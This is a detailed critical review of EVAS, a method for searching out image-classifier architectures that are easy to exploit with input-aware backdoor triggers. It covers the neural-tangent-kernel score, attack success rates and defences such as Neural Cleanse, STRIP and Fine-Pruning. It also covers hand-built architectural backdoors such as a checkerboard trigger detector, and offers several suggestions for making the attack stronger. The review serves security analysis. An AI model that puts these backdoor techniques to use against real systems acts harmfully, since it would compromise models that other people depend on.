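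Minimising this loss directly would be very slow. To evaluate a single candidate, the attacker would have to train a classifier to get $\theta_\alpha$ and then train a generator against it. If even one operation in the cell changed, the attacker would have to retrain both. EVAS scores 4,050 candidates in a run, so this would mean training up to 4,050 classifiers and as many generators.

### The neural tangent kernel

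EVAS avoids this training by estimating how easy a generator would be to train. It bases the estimate on the neural tangent kernel, a quantity Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

Take a network with a single output $f(x;\theta)$. For any image $x$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ lists how much the output would change if each weight went up slightly. The kernel compares these lists for two images. *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search* (2022) gives the standard definition:

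$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top \, \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$$

If this number is large and positive, a training step that raises the output for $x'$ also raises it for $x$. If it is zero, a small step on $x'$ leaves the output for $x$ almost unchanged. For $m$ training images, the values form an $m \times m$ matrix. Suppose $e$ is the list of current errors, one per image, and the loss is half the sum of their squares. A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the errors to roughly

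$$e_{\text{new}} \approx (I - \eta\,\Theta)\, e$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $e$ unchanged.

The kernel normally changes as the weights change. But in the limit of infinitely wide layers, and under certain conditions on the starting weights and learning rate, it stays constant throughout training, so a matrix computed before training determines how training will go. Real networks have layers of finite width, so this is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one.

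The matrix has eigenvectors, which here are patterns of error across the images that shrink independently of each other. Each step multiplies the error in pattern $i$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is that pattern's eigenvalue. The learning rate has to stay below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, or the error in the pattern with the largest eigenvalue will grow instead of shrinking. The pattern with the smallest eigenvalue then shrinks slowest. How slowly depends on the condition number

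$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

which is low when the network can learn all patterns at similar speeds. Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, used it as a measure of trainability in TE-NAS, a search method that trains none of its candidates.

As an invented example, suppose generator A has eigenvalues 8 and 4, and generator B has eigenvalues 8 and 0.08. The upper limit on the learning rate is 2/8 = 0.25 for both, so an attacker might safely use 0.125. The error in the fast pattern then disappears in one step. Each step multiplies the error in the slow pattern by 0.5 for A and 0.99 for B.

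| | Eigenvalues | Condition number | Slow error left after 10 steps | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 8 and 4 | 2 | 0.1% | 7 |
| Generator B | 8 and 0.08 | 100 | 90% | 459 |

If A's eigenvalues were 80 and 40 instead, the attacker could use a learning rate a tenth as large and get the same result. Unlike the raw gradient variance in the 2021 study, the condition number doesn't depend on the overall size of the gradients, only on how uneven the learning speeds are.

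### Scoring the generator instead of the classifier

TE-NAS computes the kernel of the classifier, to find classifiers that are easy to train. EVAS uses the kernel of the trigger generator. It joins the generator to a classifier with random weights, treats the pair as one network and asks how the final output depends on the generator's weights alone:

$$\hat{\Theta}(\vartheta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\theta} \left[ \frac{\partial f_\alpha(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta} \left( \frac{\partial f_\alpha(g(x;\vartheta);\theta)}{\partial \vartheta} \right)^{\!\top} \right]$$

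The average runs over images and over random classifier weights $\theta$, because the attacker can't know which weights the victim will start from. An architecture's score is the condition number of this matrix. If the score is low, a generator should be easy to train against the architecture, so the architecture should be easy to exploit.

The chain rule shows what the score depends on. With $\tilde{x}$ again for the altered image,

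$$\frac{\partial f_\alpha}{\partial \vartheta} = \frac{\partial f_\alpha}{\partial \tilde{x}} \, \frac{\partial \tilde{x}}{\partial \vartheta}$$

The generator has the same layout for every candidate, so differences in score come from the classifier, mainly from how it passes gradients back from its output to the pixels. Attackers also use these gradients to compute ordinary adversarial images. The score doesn't involve the target class $t$. It estimates whether a generator can move the classifier's outputs about evenly in all directions, and the attacker has to hope that this includes the direction of $t$.

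Pang and colleagues can't have computed exactly this formula. They define the classifier's output as a list of class probabilities, which sum to one, so no change to the generator can raise all of them. This gives the matrix an eigenvalue of zero and makes the condition number infinite for every architecture, apart from rounding error. Since the reported scores are finite, their program probably uses the class scores before the final softmax, or the usual matrix over pairs of images. A matrix over classes measures how evenly the generator can influence the ten classes on average, while a matrix over images measures how evenly it can learn to alter different images.

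### The check on 900 architectures

To test whether the score predicts vulnerability, Pang and colleagues generated 900 random architectures. For each one, they used CIFAR-10 to compute the score, train a classifier on clean data and measure its clean accuracy, and then train a generator against that classifier to measure the attack success rate (ASR). They report a strong negative correlation between score and ASR, as they had predicted. The score was only weakly related to clean accuracy, which was between 80% and 95% for most of the architectures.

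This is the main evidence for the method, but they show it as a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. They do give coefficients for three other relationships, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1.

A control experiment used the condition number of the classifier's own kernel, as in TE-NAS. This had a $\tau$ of −0.385 with clean accuracy but only 0.100 with attack success rate (ASR), so the generator's score isn't simply measuring how trainable the classifier is. That fits poorly with the 2021 explanation, in which trainable classifiers are the vulnerable ones. The two results don't directly conflict, though, because the attacker retrained the classifier in the 2021 backdoor test and leaves it unchanged here.

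The remaining coefficient, between clean accuracy and ASR, is negative ($\tau$ = −0.390), so the more accurate of two architectures had the lower ASR in about 70% of pairs. Pang and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the model having to perform two functions, one for clean images and one for triggered images. That explanation fits poisoned models better than these, which learned only from clean images. An alternative explanation is that more accurate classifiers may be harder to fool.

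A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how precise the score is. Pang and colleagues took a cell that EVAS had found and tried all 25 combinations of operations on two of its connections. The original cell had the lowest score, 3.48, and the highest ASR, 81.5%. But the cell with the next-lowest score, 3.68, had an ASR of only 46.8%, and one with a score of 19.43 reached 52.5%. Across all 25 cells, the published numbers give a $\tau$ of about −0.37, so the cell with the lower score had the higher ASR in 68% of pairs. The score may separate more varied architectures better, since these cells are close relatives, but it seems too loosely related to ASR to rank architectures precisely, though still useful as a rough guide.

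### The search itself

EVAS uses a form of evolution. The program starts with a pool of 50 random cells and scores them all. It then draws ten cells from the pool at random, takes the one with the lowest score and changes one of its operations at random, for instance from pooling to a skip connection. The new cell goes into the pool in place of the oldest one. The program repeats this 4,000 times and returns the best cell. (As printed, the pseudocode remembers the best cell's place in the pool rather than the cell itself, and would lose it when a new cell took that place. A working version has to keep a copy.)

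Removing the oldest cell instead of the worst is a standard precaution against lucky scores, which can occur because the score depends on random weights. If the program always kept the best scorers, a lucky cell could stay in the pool and produce descendants indefinitely. Removing the oldest means every cell eventually leaves, so a line of cells survives only if its descendants also score well.

This procedure doesn't check clean accuracy. The attacker's objective has a clean part and a trigger part, but the score approximates only the trigger part. Pang and colleagues consider this acceptable because the score is only weakly related to accuracy. The relationship works slightly against the attacker, though, because lower scores tend to go with lower accuracy, and few people would adopt an architecture with 80% accuracy when others in the same space exceed 94%. Their cell reached 94.26% on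 CIFAR-10, against about 92% for two random cells, but the algorithm as described doesn't guarantee high accuracy. An attacker could easily fix this by looking up each candidate's accuracy in the published NATS-Bench results and discarding the poor ones.

### What the method assumes

EVAS assumes that the attacker knows what kind of data the victim will use. The score needs only unlabeled images, and Pang and colleagues found a cell with CIFAR-10 and reused it on two other datasets, so the search may not depend much on the exact data. The generator probably depends more on the data, because the attacker fits it to a copy of the classifier trained on the same dataset as the victim's.

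EVAS also relies on a very small search space, the one from NATS-Bench, where 4,050 evaluations could cover about a quarter of the cells. Scoring 4,050 different cells at random would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten lowest-scoring cells. The evolutionary search may therefore add little here, and an attacker could simply score every cell. A good search strategy would matter much more in larger spaces such as the DARTS space, which has about 242 billion cells.

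The riskiest assumption is that a score computed before training predicts behaviour after it. In EVAS, this must hold for two networks at once, because the score comes from an untrained generator and an untrained classifier, while the attack uses the generator against the classifier after both are trained.

### How reliable training-free scores are

The theory gives some reason to expect such scores to work. *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search* cites results showing that the kernel stays nearly constant in sufficiently large finite networks, and that the conclusions should extend to any reasonable architecture. Experiments in the NATS-Bench space also provide some support. Chen and colleagues found a $\tau$ of −0.42 between the classifier's condition number and its test accuracy, close to the −0.385 in the EVAS paper. *Understanding and Accelerating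 Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) reports −0.59 for a similar measure.

The results are much weaker in other search spaces. Mok, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel from a Practical Perspective*, tested three kernel scores on about 1,000 architectures from each of several spaces. They reproduced the earlier results in the NATS-Bench space, but in the others the condition number was a poor guide to final accuracy. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The last column shows their own score, computed after one epoch of training. It measures how closely the kernel matches the labels, that is, whether images of the same class have similar gradients.

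| Search space | Condition number before training | Label-based score after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.094 | 0.308 |
| DARTS | 0.145 | 0.408 |
| ENAS | 0.162 | 0.416 |
| NASNet | 0.146 | 0.357 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.013 | 0.396 |

A $\tau$ of 0.145 means ranking about 57% of pairs correctly, when chance would give 50%. Mok and colleagues think the theory's main assumption is at fault. When they trained five random architectures, the kernels changed rapidly in the first epochs and soon had little in common with the starting ones. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that predictions from the infinite-width theory also failed for practical networks in tests in three other areas, including optimisation.

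The 2023 version of the EVAS paper cites Mok and colleagues as evidence that the kernel is an effective predictor of trainability, which is a generous reading of their study. Their main conclusion is that kernel scores taken before training are unreliable for choosing architectures. This doesn't directly contradict the claim, because they measured final accuracy rather than early learning speed.

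Even in the NATS-Bench space, simple counts do at least as well. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 existing ways of ranking all 15,625 cells without training them. On CIFAR-10, the TE-NAS score, which combines the condition number with a measure of how complex a function the network can represent, had a rank correlation of 0.735 with accuracy, compared with 0.753 for the number of parameters. In a similar comparison by Zhou and colleagues, TE-NAS did worse than a count of arithmetic operations on all three datasets.

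These studies tested how well scores predict accuracy, whereas the EVAS score predicts attack success, so they don't refute the 900-architecture check. They do suggest testing whether the score still predicts ASR in a larger space such as that of DARTS, since the classifier's condition number lost most of its predictive value there. They also suggest testing whether a parameter count predicts ASR just as well, which would mean the kernel adds little.

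A rough score could still be good enough for an attacker. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, points out that a condition number computed from a small sample of images is noisy and possibly biased, but that search methods mainly use it to discard bad architectures rather than to find the best one. An attacker could likewise use the score to discard the most robust cells, then train classifiers and generators for a few dozen of the rest and publish the most vulnerable.

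The attacker could also use a little training to correct the score, as Yang and colleagues did for accuracy. They trained about 6% of the architectures for 15% of the usual time, which took around 1% of the time needed to train them all, and used the results to adjust the ranking of the others. In a space where architectures differ only in width, this raised the rank correlation from 0.747 to 0.894. Pang and colleagues had already trained classifiers and generators for nearly 6% of the NATS-Bench space for their 900-architecture check. They could have used those results to correct their score in the same way, or picked the most vulnerable of the 900.

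## How well the steered architectures work as attacks

Pang and colleagues compared one cell found by EVAS with three other architectures, and the cell had the highest attack success rate (ASR) in every comparison. In the test closest to the attack they describe, where the victim retrains the network from scratch, the cell's lead over a standard hand-designed network was large on CIFAR-10 but only 5 percentage points on CIFAR-100. They report no repeated runs, and no one else seems to have replicated the results.

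### Attacking a known network

Pang and colleagues used the cell found by a search on CIFAR-10 in all their tests. They compared it with ResNet18, a common hand-designed network, and with two cells drawn at random from the NATS-Bench space. They trained each architecture on clean data, trained a new trigger generator against the resulting network and measured how often the network classified altered test images as the target class. They repeated this on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet16, which has 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. The table gives this rate (ASR), with clean accuracy in brackets.

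| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS cell | 81.5% (94.3%) | 61.0% (71.5%) | 55.8% (45.9%) |
| ResNet18 | 59.7% (96.1%) | 53.5% (78.1%) | 42.3% (47.6%) |
| Random I | 53.2% (91.9%) | 42.4% (67.1%) | 37.5% (39.3%) |
| Random II | 47.0% (92.1%) | 47.2% (67.2%) | 32.2% (39.5%) |

The generator also fooled ResNet18, which nobody had chosen for its weaknesses, about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. The 22-point gap is therefore a better measure of the architecture's effect than the 81.5%. The gap was 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on ImageNet16.

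The cell beat both random cells by at least 13 points on all three datasets. Each dataset required training a new classifier and a new generator, so one lucky set of weights can't explain the result. This is the best evidence that the vulnerability comes from the architecture.

These figures flatter the attack, because they assume that the attacker has a copy of the victim's trained weights.

The generator's training was also short, with 25 epochs for the part that makes the mask and 10 for the part that makes the pattern. The ASR therefore partly reflects how fast a generator learns, which the EVAS score is meant to predict, and longer training might narrow the gap. Pang and colleagues don't report how much of each image the generators changed. If they made larger changes for one architecture than for another, the comparison would be less fair.

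A victim would have some reason not to adopt the cell, because it was less accurate than ResNet18, by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.6 points on CIFAR-100.

### When the victim retrains

EVAS targets victims who train the architecture themselves, from new random weights. To simulate this on the two CIFAR datasets, Pang and colleagues kept each generator fixed, retrained the classifier from a different random start and measured the ASR again.

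| Architecture | CIFAR-10, original network | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-100, original network | CIFAR-100, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS cell | 81.5% | 64.6% | 61.0% | 49.5% |
| ResNet18 | 59.7% | 31.2% | 53.5% | 44.4% |
| Random I | 53.2% | 39.7% | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Random II | 47.0% | 45.0% | 47.2% | 39.2% |

On CIFAR-10 the attack worked almost two times in three, about twice as often as against ResNet18. That rate would be useful to an attacker who has never seen the victim's weights or tampered with the training data. On CIFAR-100 its success rate was only 5 percentage points higher than against ResNet18.

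Pang and colleagues suggest that retraining affects backdoors in an architecture less than backdoors in weights. The table gives little support for this. On CIFAR-10, the EVAS cell lost 17 points, which is less than ResNet18 lost but more than either random cell. On CIFAR-100, it lost more than all three of the other architectures. The cell is usually still ahead after retraining because it started ahead, not because its vulnerability is more durable.

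They also say that the search enforces insensitivity to the classifier's starting weights. The score does average over random starting weights, but it estimates how easily an attacker could train a new generator against each resulting network, not whether a generator fitted to one network will work on another. EVAS therefore never selected for the property that this test requires.

Some transfer of triggers between separately trained networks is normal. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most triggers found in untampered models worked better on other models in the same family, such as VGG, than on models outside it. One kind worked well across families, probably because it came from the dataset. The choice of optimiser and learning-rate schedule also affected some triggers. The EVAS test changed only the random initialisation, so a victim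 who used different training settings might be harder to attack.

The attacker could probably do better than Pang and colleagues did by training the generator against several copies of the architecture at once, instead of one. This is a standard way to make misleading images work on unseen networks.

### Fine-tuning and a little poisoning

A victim might instead fine-tune the attacker's trained model on clean data. Pang and colleagues tested this with 50 epochs of training. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 81.5% to 74.4% for the EVAS cell and from 59.7% to 53.9% for ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, the EVAS cell ended at 53.5% and ResNet18 at 50.4%, a lead of only about 3 points.

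On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning reduced the second random cell from 47.2% to 25.4%, although the paper calls the effect marginal for all the architectures. Fine-tuning also seems to have harmed the networks. On CIFAR-10, all four lost between 4 and 6 points of clean accuracy, even though they were training on clean data for the same task. A victim who saw that loss would probably change the settings, so the test is weak evidence about careful fine-tuning.

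The attack succeeds more often when the attacker can also add a few images to the fine-tuning data. Pang and colleagues used the generator to make altered images, and poisoning 0.01% of the data with them raised the ASR to about 100% with no visible loss of clean accuracy. That would be five images if the victim fine-tuned on the whole CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000. Wu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data, a hundred times that proportion, when they measured how different architectures react to poisoned images.

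Five poisoned images may be enough because the generator already fools the network most of the time, so the poison only has to work on the remaining cases. But Pang and colleagues ran this test only on the EVAS cell. A generator fitted to ResNet18 might benefit just as much, in which case the result would be due to input-aware triggers, not the architecture. The attacker also gives up the main advantage of EVAS, which is that the victim's data stays clean.

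### Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Pang and colleagues also tested the cell against three standard backdoor defences. Neural Cleanse inspects a trained model. For each class $t$, it looks for the smallest single patch that moves images from the other classes into $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[\, \ell\big(f(x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m),\, t\big) \,\big] + \lambda \, \|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ and pattern $p$ are the same for every image, and the last term penalises large masks. In a model with a patch backdoor, the target class needs a much smaller mask than the others. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual each mask size $s_t$ is by

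$$\frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a mask size from the median. It flags a class with an unusually small mask if the score is above 2. As an invented example, suppose the median mask covers 50 pixels, the MAD is 8 and one class needs only 9 pixels. That class scores 41 / 11.9 = 3.5.

STRIP instead inspects inputs. It blends each incoming image with various clean images and measures the entropy of the model's predictions, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. Blending usually makes the model unsure, which raises the entropy, but a strong fixed trigger keeps forcing the same answer, so unusually low entropy is suspicious. Researchers score such a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random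 clean one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

Neural Cleanse and STRIP both rely on a trigger that works on many images. An input-aware trigger fits only one image, so Neural Cleanse has no single patch to find, and STRIP tends to break the trigger when it blends the image with another one. On the three datasets, the EVAS cell scored between 0.62 and 0.90 on Neural Cleanse, and STRIP's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51.

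An appendix to the paper shows that the architecture contributes little to evading these defenses. Pang and colleagues ran the same tests on CIFAR-10 with generators trained against the other three networks. ResNet18 scored 1.11 on Neural Cleanse, and the two random cells scored 1.13 and 1.51, all below the detection threshold of 2. STRIP did no better than guessing on any of the three, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.52.

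Every network passed, and the EVAS paper attributes the evasion mainly to the input-aware triggers. This is a weaker claim than the one in the abstract, which lists evasion of defences among the properties of EVAS. It would have been surprising for Neural Cleanse to flag any of the four models, because they were trained only on clean data and the defence never examines the generator, which is a separate network. The paper includes no patch-backdoored model to check that the two defences were working.

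Comparing the parts of an image that most influenced each network's answer didn't distinguish the EVAS cell from random cells either. Pang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to highlight those parts in 100 clean images, then measured how far the highlighted areas of two networks overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The EVAS cell overlapped with the two random cells by about 0.6, almost as much as the random cells did with each other. All three overlapped less with ResNet18, at 0.52 to 0.54.

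### Fine-Pruning

Fine-Pruning changes the model without first trying to detect anything. It removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, since a planted backdoor often uses spare capacity, and then fine-tunes what is left. Pang and colleagues say that it reduces the ASR of the EVAS cell even less than that of ResNet18. Their own figures support this on only one of three datasets:

| Dataset | EVAS cell | Points lost | ResNet18 | Points lost |
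|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% → 72.6% | 9.0 | 59.7% → 51.0% | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.0% → 54.6% | 6.4 | 53.5% → 38.5% | 15.0 |
| ImageNet16 | 55.8% → 32.6% | 23.3 | 42.3% → 27.6% | 14.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the EVAS cell and ResNet18 lost nearly the same number of ASR points, although the EVAS cell lost a slightly smaller share of its starting ASR. On ImageNet16, the EVAS cell lost far more than ResNet18, and its lead fell from 14 points to 5.

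For the EVAS cell on the CIFAR datasets, pruning seems to have done very little. Fine-tuning alone lowered the ASR to 74.4% on CIFAR-10 and 53.5% on CIFAR-100, within 2 points of the figures with pruning. One would expect this if clean training left no group of idle neurons reserved for triggers. It also fits Pang and colleagues' suggestion that the vulnerability may be spread over the whole network. ImageNet16 had no test of fine-tuning alone, so it isn't clear what caused the large loss there.

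### Changing one operation

Pang and colleagues varied the cell's operations to find out what makes it exploitable. They kept its skip connection from the first node to the last and replaced the convolutions on its other five connections with every combination of 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions, which gives 2^5 = 32 cells. The ASR ranged from 48.5% to 87.1%, with a median of 58%. Nineteen of the cells scored below ResNet18's 59.7%, although Pang and colleagues describe all 32 as having a high ASR.

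The strongest cell, at 87.1%, appears to be the original EVAS cell measured again. Its closest relatives are much weaker:

| Connection changed in the strongest cell | Change | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Node 0 to 1 | 3×3 to 1×1 | 52.6% | 92.8% |
| Node 0 to 2 | 1×1 to 3×3 | 59.9% | 94.2% |
| Node 1 to 2 | 1×1 to 3×3 | 57.2% | 94.4% |
| Node 1 to 3 | 1×1 to 3×3 | 48.5% | 94.1% |
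| Node 2 to 3 | 3×3 to 1×1 | 54.0% | 93.5% |

Each change lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 27 to 39 points. Enlarging the convolution between nodes 1 and 2 lowered it by 30 points without reducing accuracy. A victim who slightly adjusted the attacker's cell before training it might therefore remove most of the extra vulnerability without knowing it was there.

Pang and colleagues hypothesise that particular combinations of 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions create "shortcuts" that recognise trigger patterns, but they leave the causes to later work. If they are right, the effect must depend on an exact combination, because switching any one connection between 1×1 and 3×3 changes the ASR by less than 6 points, averaged over the 32 cells.

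Comparing the two strongest cells also doesn't reveal an obvious mechanism. They have the same operations on three of the five connections, but the two connections into node 2 are both 1×1 convolutions in the strongest cell and both 3×3 in the runner-up, which reached 79.7%. The two cells that mix the sizes on those connections reached only 57.2% and 59.9%. A shortcut could work when the two convolutions are the same size and fail when they differ, but nobody has traced one inside a trained network.

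A simpler pattern appears in the separate set of 25 cells, which differ from the original on up to two connections. One of the two is the direct connection from the cell's first node to its last. Averaging their figures by the operation on that connection gives:

| Operation on the direct connection | Mean ASR of five cells |
|---|---|
| Zeroize (no connection) | 35.8% |
| 3×3 convolution | 41.7% |
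| 1×1 convolution | 47.3% |
| 3×3 average pooling | 49.5% |
| Skip connection | 59.8% |

The skip connection still comes first, at 54.4%, if the EVAS cell is left out. Cutting the connection in the EVAS cell reduced its ASR from 81.5% to 27.0%. Skip connections pass gradients well, which should make a generator easier to train. That could also explain why the typical cell among the 32, all of which have this skip connection, is about as vulnerable as ResNet18, which also has skip connections. The pattern comes from 25 closely related cells and may not hold elsewhere. The skip connection would explain an ASR of 55% or 60%, but not the jump to over 80%.

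### How much could be noise

An isolated peak among much lower values could be a lucky measurement. With 10,000 test images, an ASR of 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points from sampling. Training adds more uncertainty, because a different random start gives a different classifier and generator. Measuring that uncertainty requires several runs per architecture, but Pang and colleagues give a single figure for each result, with no error bars.

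Two cells seem to appear in both the set of 25 and the set of 32, which allows a rough check of whether their ASRs are repeatable. The EVAS cell had an ASR of 81.5% in the set of 25 and 87.1% in the set of 32. The cell with a 1×1 convolution between nodes 0 and 1 had 46.8% and 52.6%. Both cells scored between 5 and 6 points higher in the set of 32, so the two experiments may have used slightly different settings. The gap between the cells was about 35 points both times, so the peak is unlikely to be due only to a generator that happened to train well.

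The EVAS network could still be a classifier that happened to train badly. The EVAS cell has a clean accuracy of 94.26% in both sets, so Pang and colleagues probably reused the same trained network. In the retraining test, they trained a second network but attacked it with the old generator. Training a new generator against that second network would show whether the cell reliably reaches 80% on CIFAR-10. Its lead over the random cells on the other two datasets suggests that at least part of the effect would remain.

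Measurements of one cell differ by 5 or 6 points, which makes the smaller gaps less convincing. The 33-point gap to ResNet18 after retraining on CIFAR-10 is far larger than this variation, but the 5-point gap on CIFAR-100 and the 3-point gap after fine-tuning are not.

In the retraining results, three of the eight clean accuracies match those of the original networks to a hundredth of a point, which on 10,000 images means the same number of correct answers. That would be very unlikely for networks trained from different random weights, so some of the accuracy figures may have been carried over from the earlier table. The attack success rates all differ, so this needn't affect the main comparison.

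Pang and colleagues describe the cell as one sample of what EVAS finds and don't report the ASR of cells from other runs, so it is also unclear how typical the cell is. An attacker who can measure the ASR before publishing needs only one good cell, but the result doesn't show how often the search produces one.

### Attempts by others

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of EVAS or extended it to a larger search space, although its code is public. An undated university listing for the paper by Pang and colleagues shows three citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications.

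The most thorough later discussion is *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute. It includes no new tests of EVAS and says that studies of this kind lack the scale and diversity of work on other backdoors. It describes EVAS as adding a malicious reward that selects architectures with a dormant "shortcut" subgraph, which treats the shortcut hypothesis as established. However, the EVAS cell consists entirely of standard operations, and nobody has identified a dormant part in it. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024) mentions architecture search only as a way for its hand-built trigger detector to reach a victim.

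The closest thing to an independent test had a mostly negative result. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tried to make DARTS find an architecture that responds to a fixed trigger. They first had the search maximise the loss on triggered images, but this produced networks that did badly on all images. They then had it maximise the difference between the losses on triggered and clean images, while training the weights only on the ordinary task.

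On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, the difference grew in the intended direction, but it was too small to meaningfully change the network's predictions, and a few epochs of fine-tuning removed it. The only backdoors from this search that survived used impossible inputs, such as negative pixel values. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think the DARTS search space can't express the more complex connections that a backdoor needs.

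This doesn't contradict the EVAS results, because the two attacks depend on the architecture in different ways. A fixed trigger works only if the classifier reacts to one pattern it has never seen in training. With an input-aware trigger, a generator with more than a million weights learns to produce whatever changes the classifier already responds to.

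## Whether a searched architecture contains a backdoor or is only easier to attack

The EVAS cell looks more like an unusually vulnerable architecture that an attacker chose deliberately than one that contains a backdoor. Nobody has found a part of it that recognises triggers, and similar triggers also work on ordinary networks, in some cases about as often. But Pang and colleagues didn't run the experiments that could rule out a backdoor, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as one.

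### Two readings of the same result

Pang and colleagues define a backdoor by how a model treats clean and triggered images, not by how it came to behave that way. There is a good case for calling EVAS a backdoor, because the attacker deliberately selects the weakness, the victim's own clean training reproduces it, and the attacker exploits it with a generator prepared in advance. The victim's model passes ordinary accuracy tests but often fails when the attacker wants it to.

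However, the EVAS cell contains only standard operations. With a planted backdoor, only the attacker knows the trigger, but anyone with the EVAS cell and similar data could train their own generator and should do about as well as the attacker. The same method also works on ResNet18, though less often. Releasing the cell while knowing it is easy to attack would be dishonest, but that doesn't make the weakness a backdoor.

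Intent doesn't settle whether a network contains a backdoor either. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" for weaknesses in clean models, because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. EVAS is a borderline case by this standard, since the attacker chose the architecture but didn't tamper with the model. The search space is small enough that a search with no attacker involved could return the same architecture. If intent decided the question, one of two identical networks would contain a backdoor and the other wouldn't. Testing a network also can't reveal intent, though intent matters for assigning blame.

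A test can reveal whether the network has a mechanism for recognising triggers, and hand-built examples show what one looks like.

### A real trigger detector

Bober-Irizar and colleagues built a trigger detector into several image classifiers. In AlexNet, for example, they replaced a pooling layer after the last convolution and added a connection to it directly from the input image. The new layer looks for a small checkerboard by computing

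$$A = \text{avgpool}\big[(e^{\beta x} - \delta)^{\alpha}\big] \times \text{avgpool}\big[(e^{-\beta x} - \delta)^{\alpha}\big]$$

where $x$ is a pixel value between −1 (black) and 1 (white), avgpool takes the average over a 3×3 area, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are constants. White pixels make the left factor large and black pixels make the right factor large, so the product is large only if the area contains both.

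With $\beta = \delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, the settings given for a simpler version, a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels scores about 12,400, an all-white area about 2, and a mid-grey area 0. The layer adds this score to the signals passed to the final layers, where a very large score outweighs the other signals.

The detector's formula has no weights to learn, so retraining doesn't affect it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues trained a VGG-11 network with the detector on CIFAR-10, reset all its weights and trained it again on photographs of twelve celebrities. The checkerboard trigger then cut its accuracy to that of random guessing, and in their examples the network labelled every triggered photograph as Will Smith. Two backdoors planted in the weights had no effect after the same retraining. The researchers trained each model 50 times. A survey by Childress and colleagues describes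 a later hand-built detector that kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.2% after clean retraining on ImageNet, while the ASR of a backdoor from data poisoning fell below 2%.

The checkerboard detector differs from EVAS in that it works whatever the weights are. The EVAS paper mistakenly says that the detector has to be activated with poisoned training data, but the retraining used clean data.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues conclude that a lasting backdoor needs a path from input to output with no learned weights that could cancel the trigger, and a detector that doesn't depend on weights. The EVAS cell seems to have neither. Its skip connection carries data across the cell unchanged, but learned weights must process the image before it reaches the first cell, because an image has three channels and the first stage of the network has sixteen.

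The layout can't specify a target class either, because networks in the NATS-Bench space treat all output classes alike. Before training, nothing distinguishes the output for cats from the output for trucks. The choice of target must therefore come from the trained weights and the generator, and the architecture can only make the target easier for the generator to reach. The checkerboard detector has the same limitation, so its attacker can corrupt a prediction but can't choose the new one. In this respect the detector fits the usual definition of a backdoor less well than EVAS does, even though it clearly has a hidden mechanism.

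Removing the extra connection would completely disable the checkerboard detector, whereas changing the size of any one convolution in the EVAS cell left more than half of its ASR intact. Some mechanism may account for the lost ASR, but most of the vulnerability doesn't depend on the exact combination of convolutions.

Ma and colleagues describe another hand-built design, a detector that an attacker can add to a network after training. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) targets systems that process several users' requests in a batch. Its hand-built changes to the architecture let an attacker read or control the results of other users in the same batch. This attack requires information to pass between inputs, which the operations in an EVAS cell don't allow.

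### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A network can respond to triggers even if nobody built a trigger detector into it or planted the weakness. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has learned from its training data to associate playing fields with schools. An adversary could exploit this association to disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it.

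In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues call such weaknesses natural backdoors. They found them in all 56 normally trained models they downloaded (40 for images, 14 for text and two for analysing software). Using 20 kinds of planted backdoor as a guide, they looked for triggers of the same form that already worked on these clean models. They counted a trigger on an image model only if it was no larger than the planted kind.

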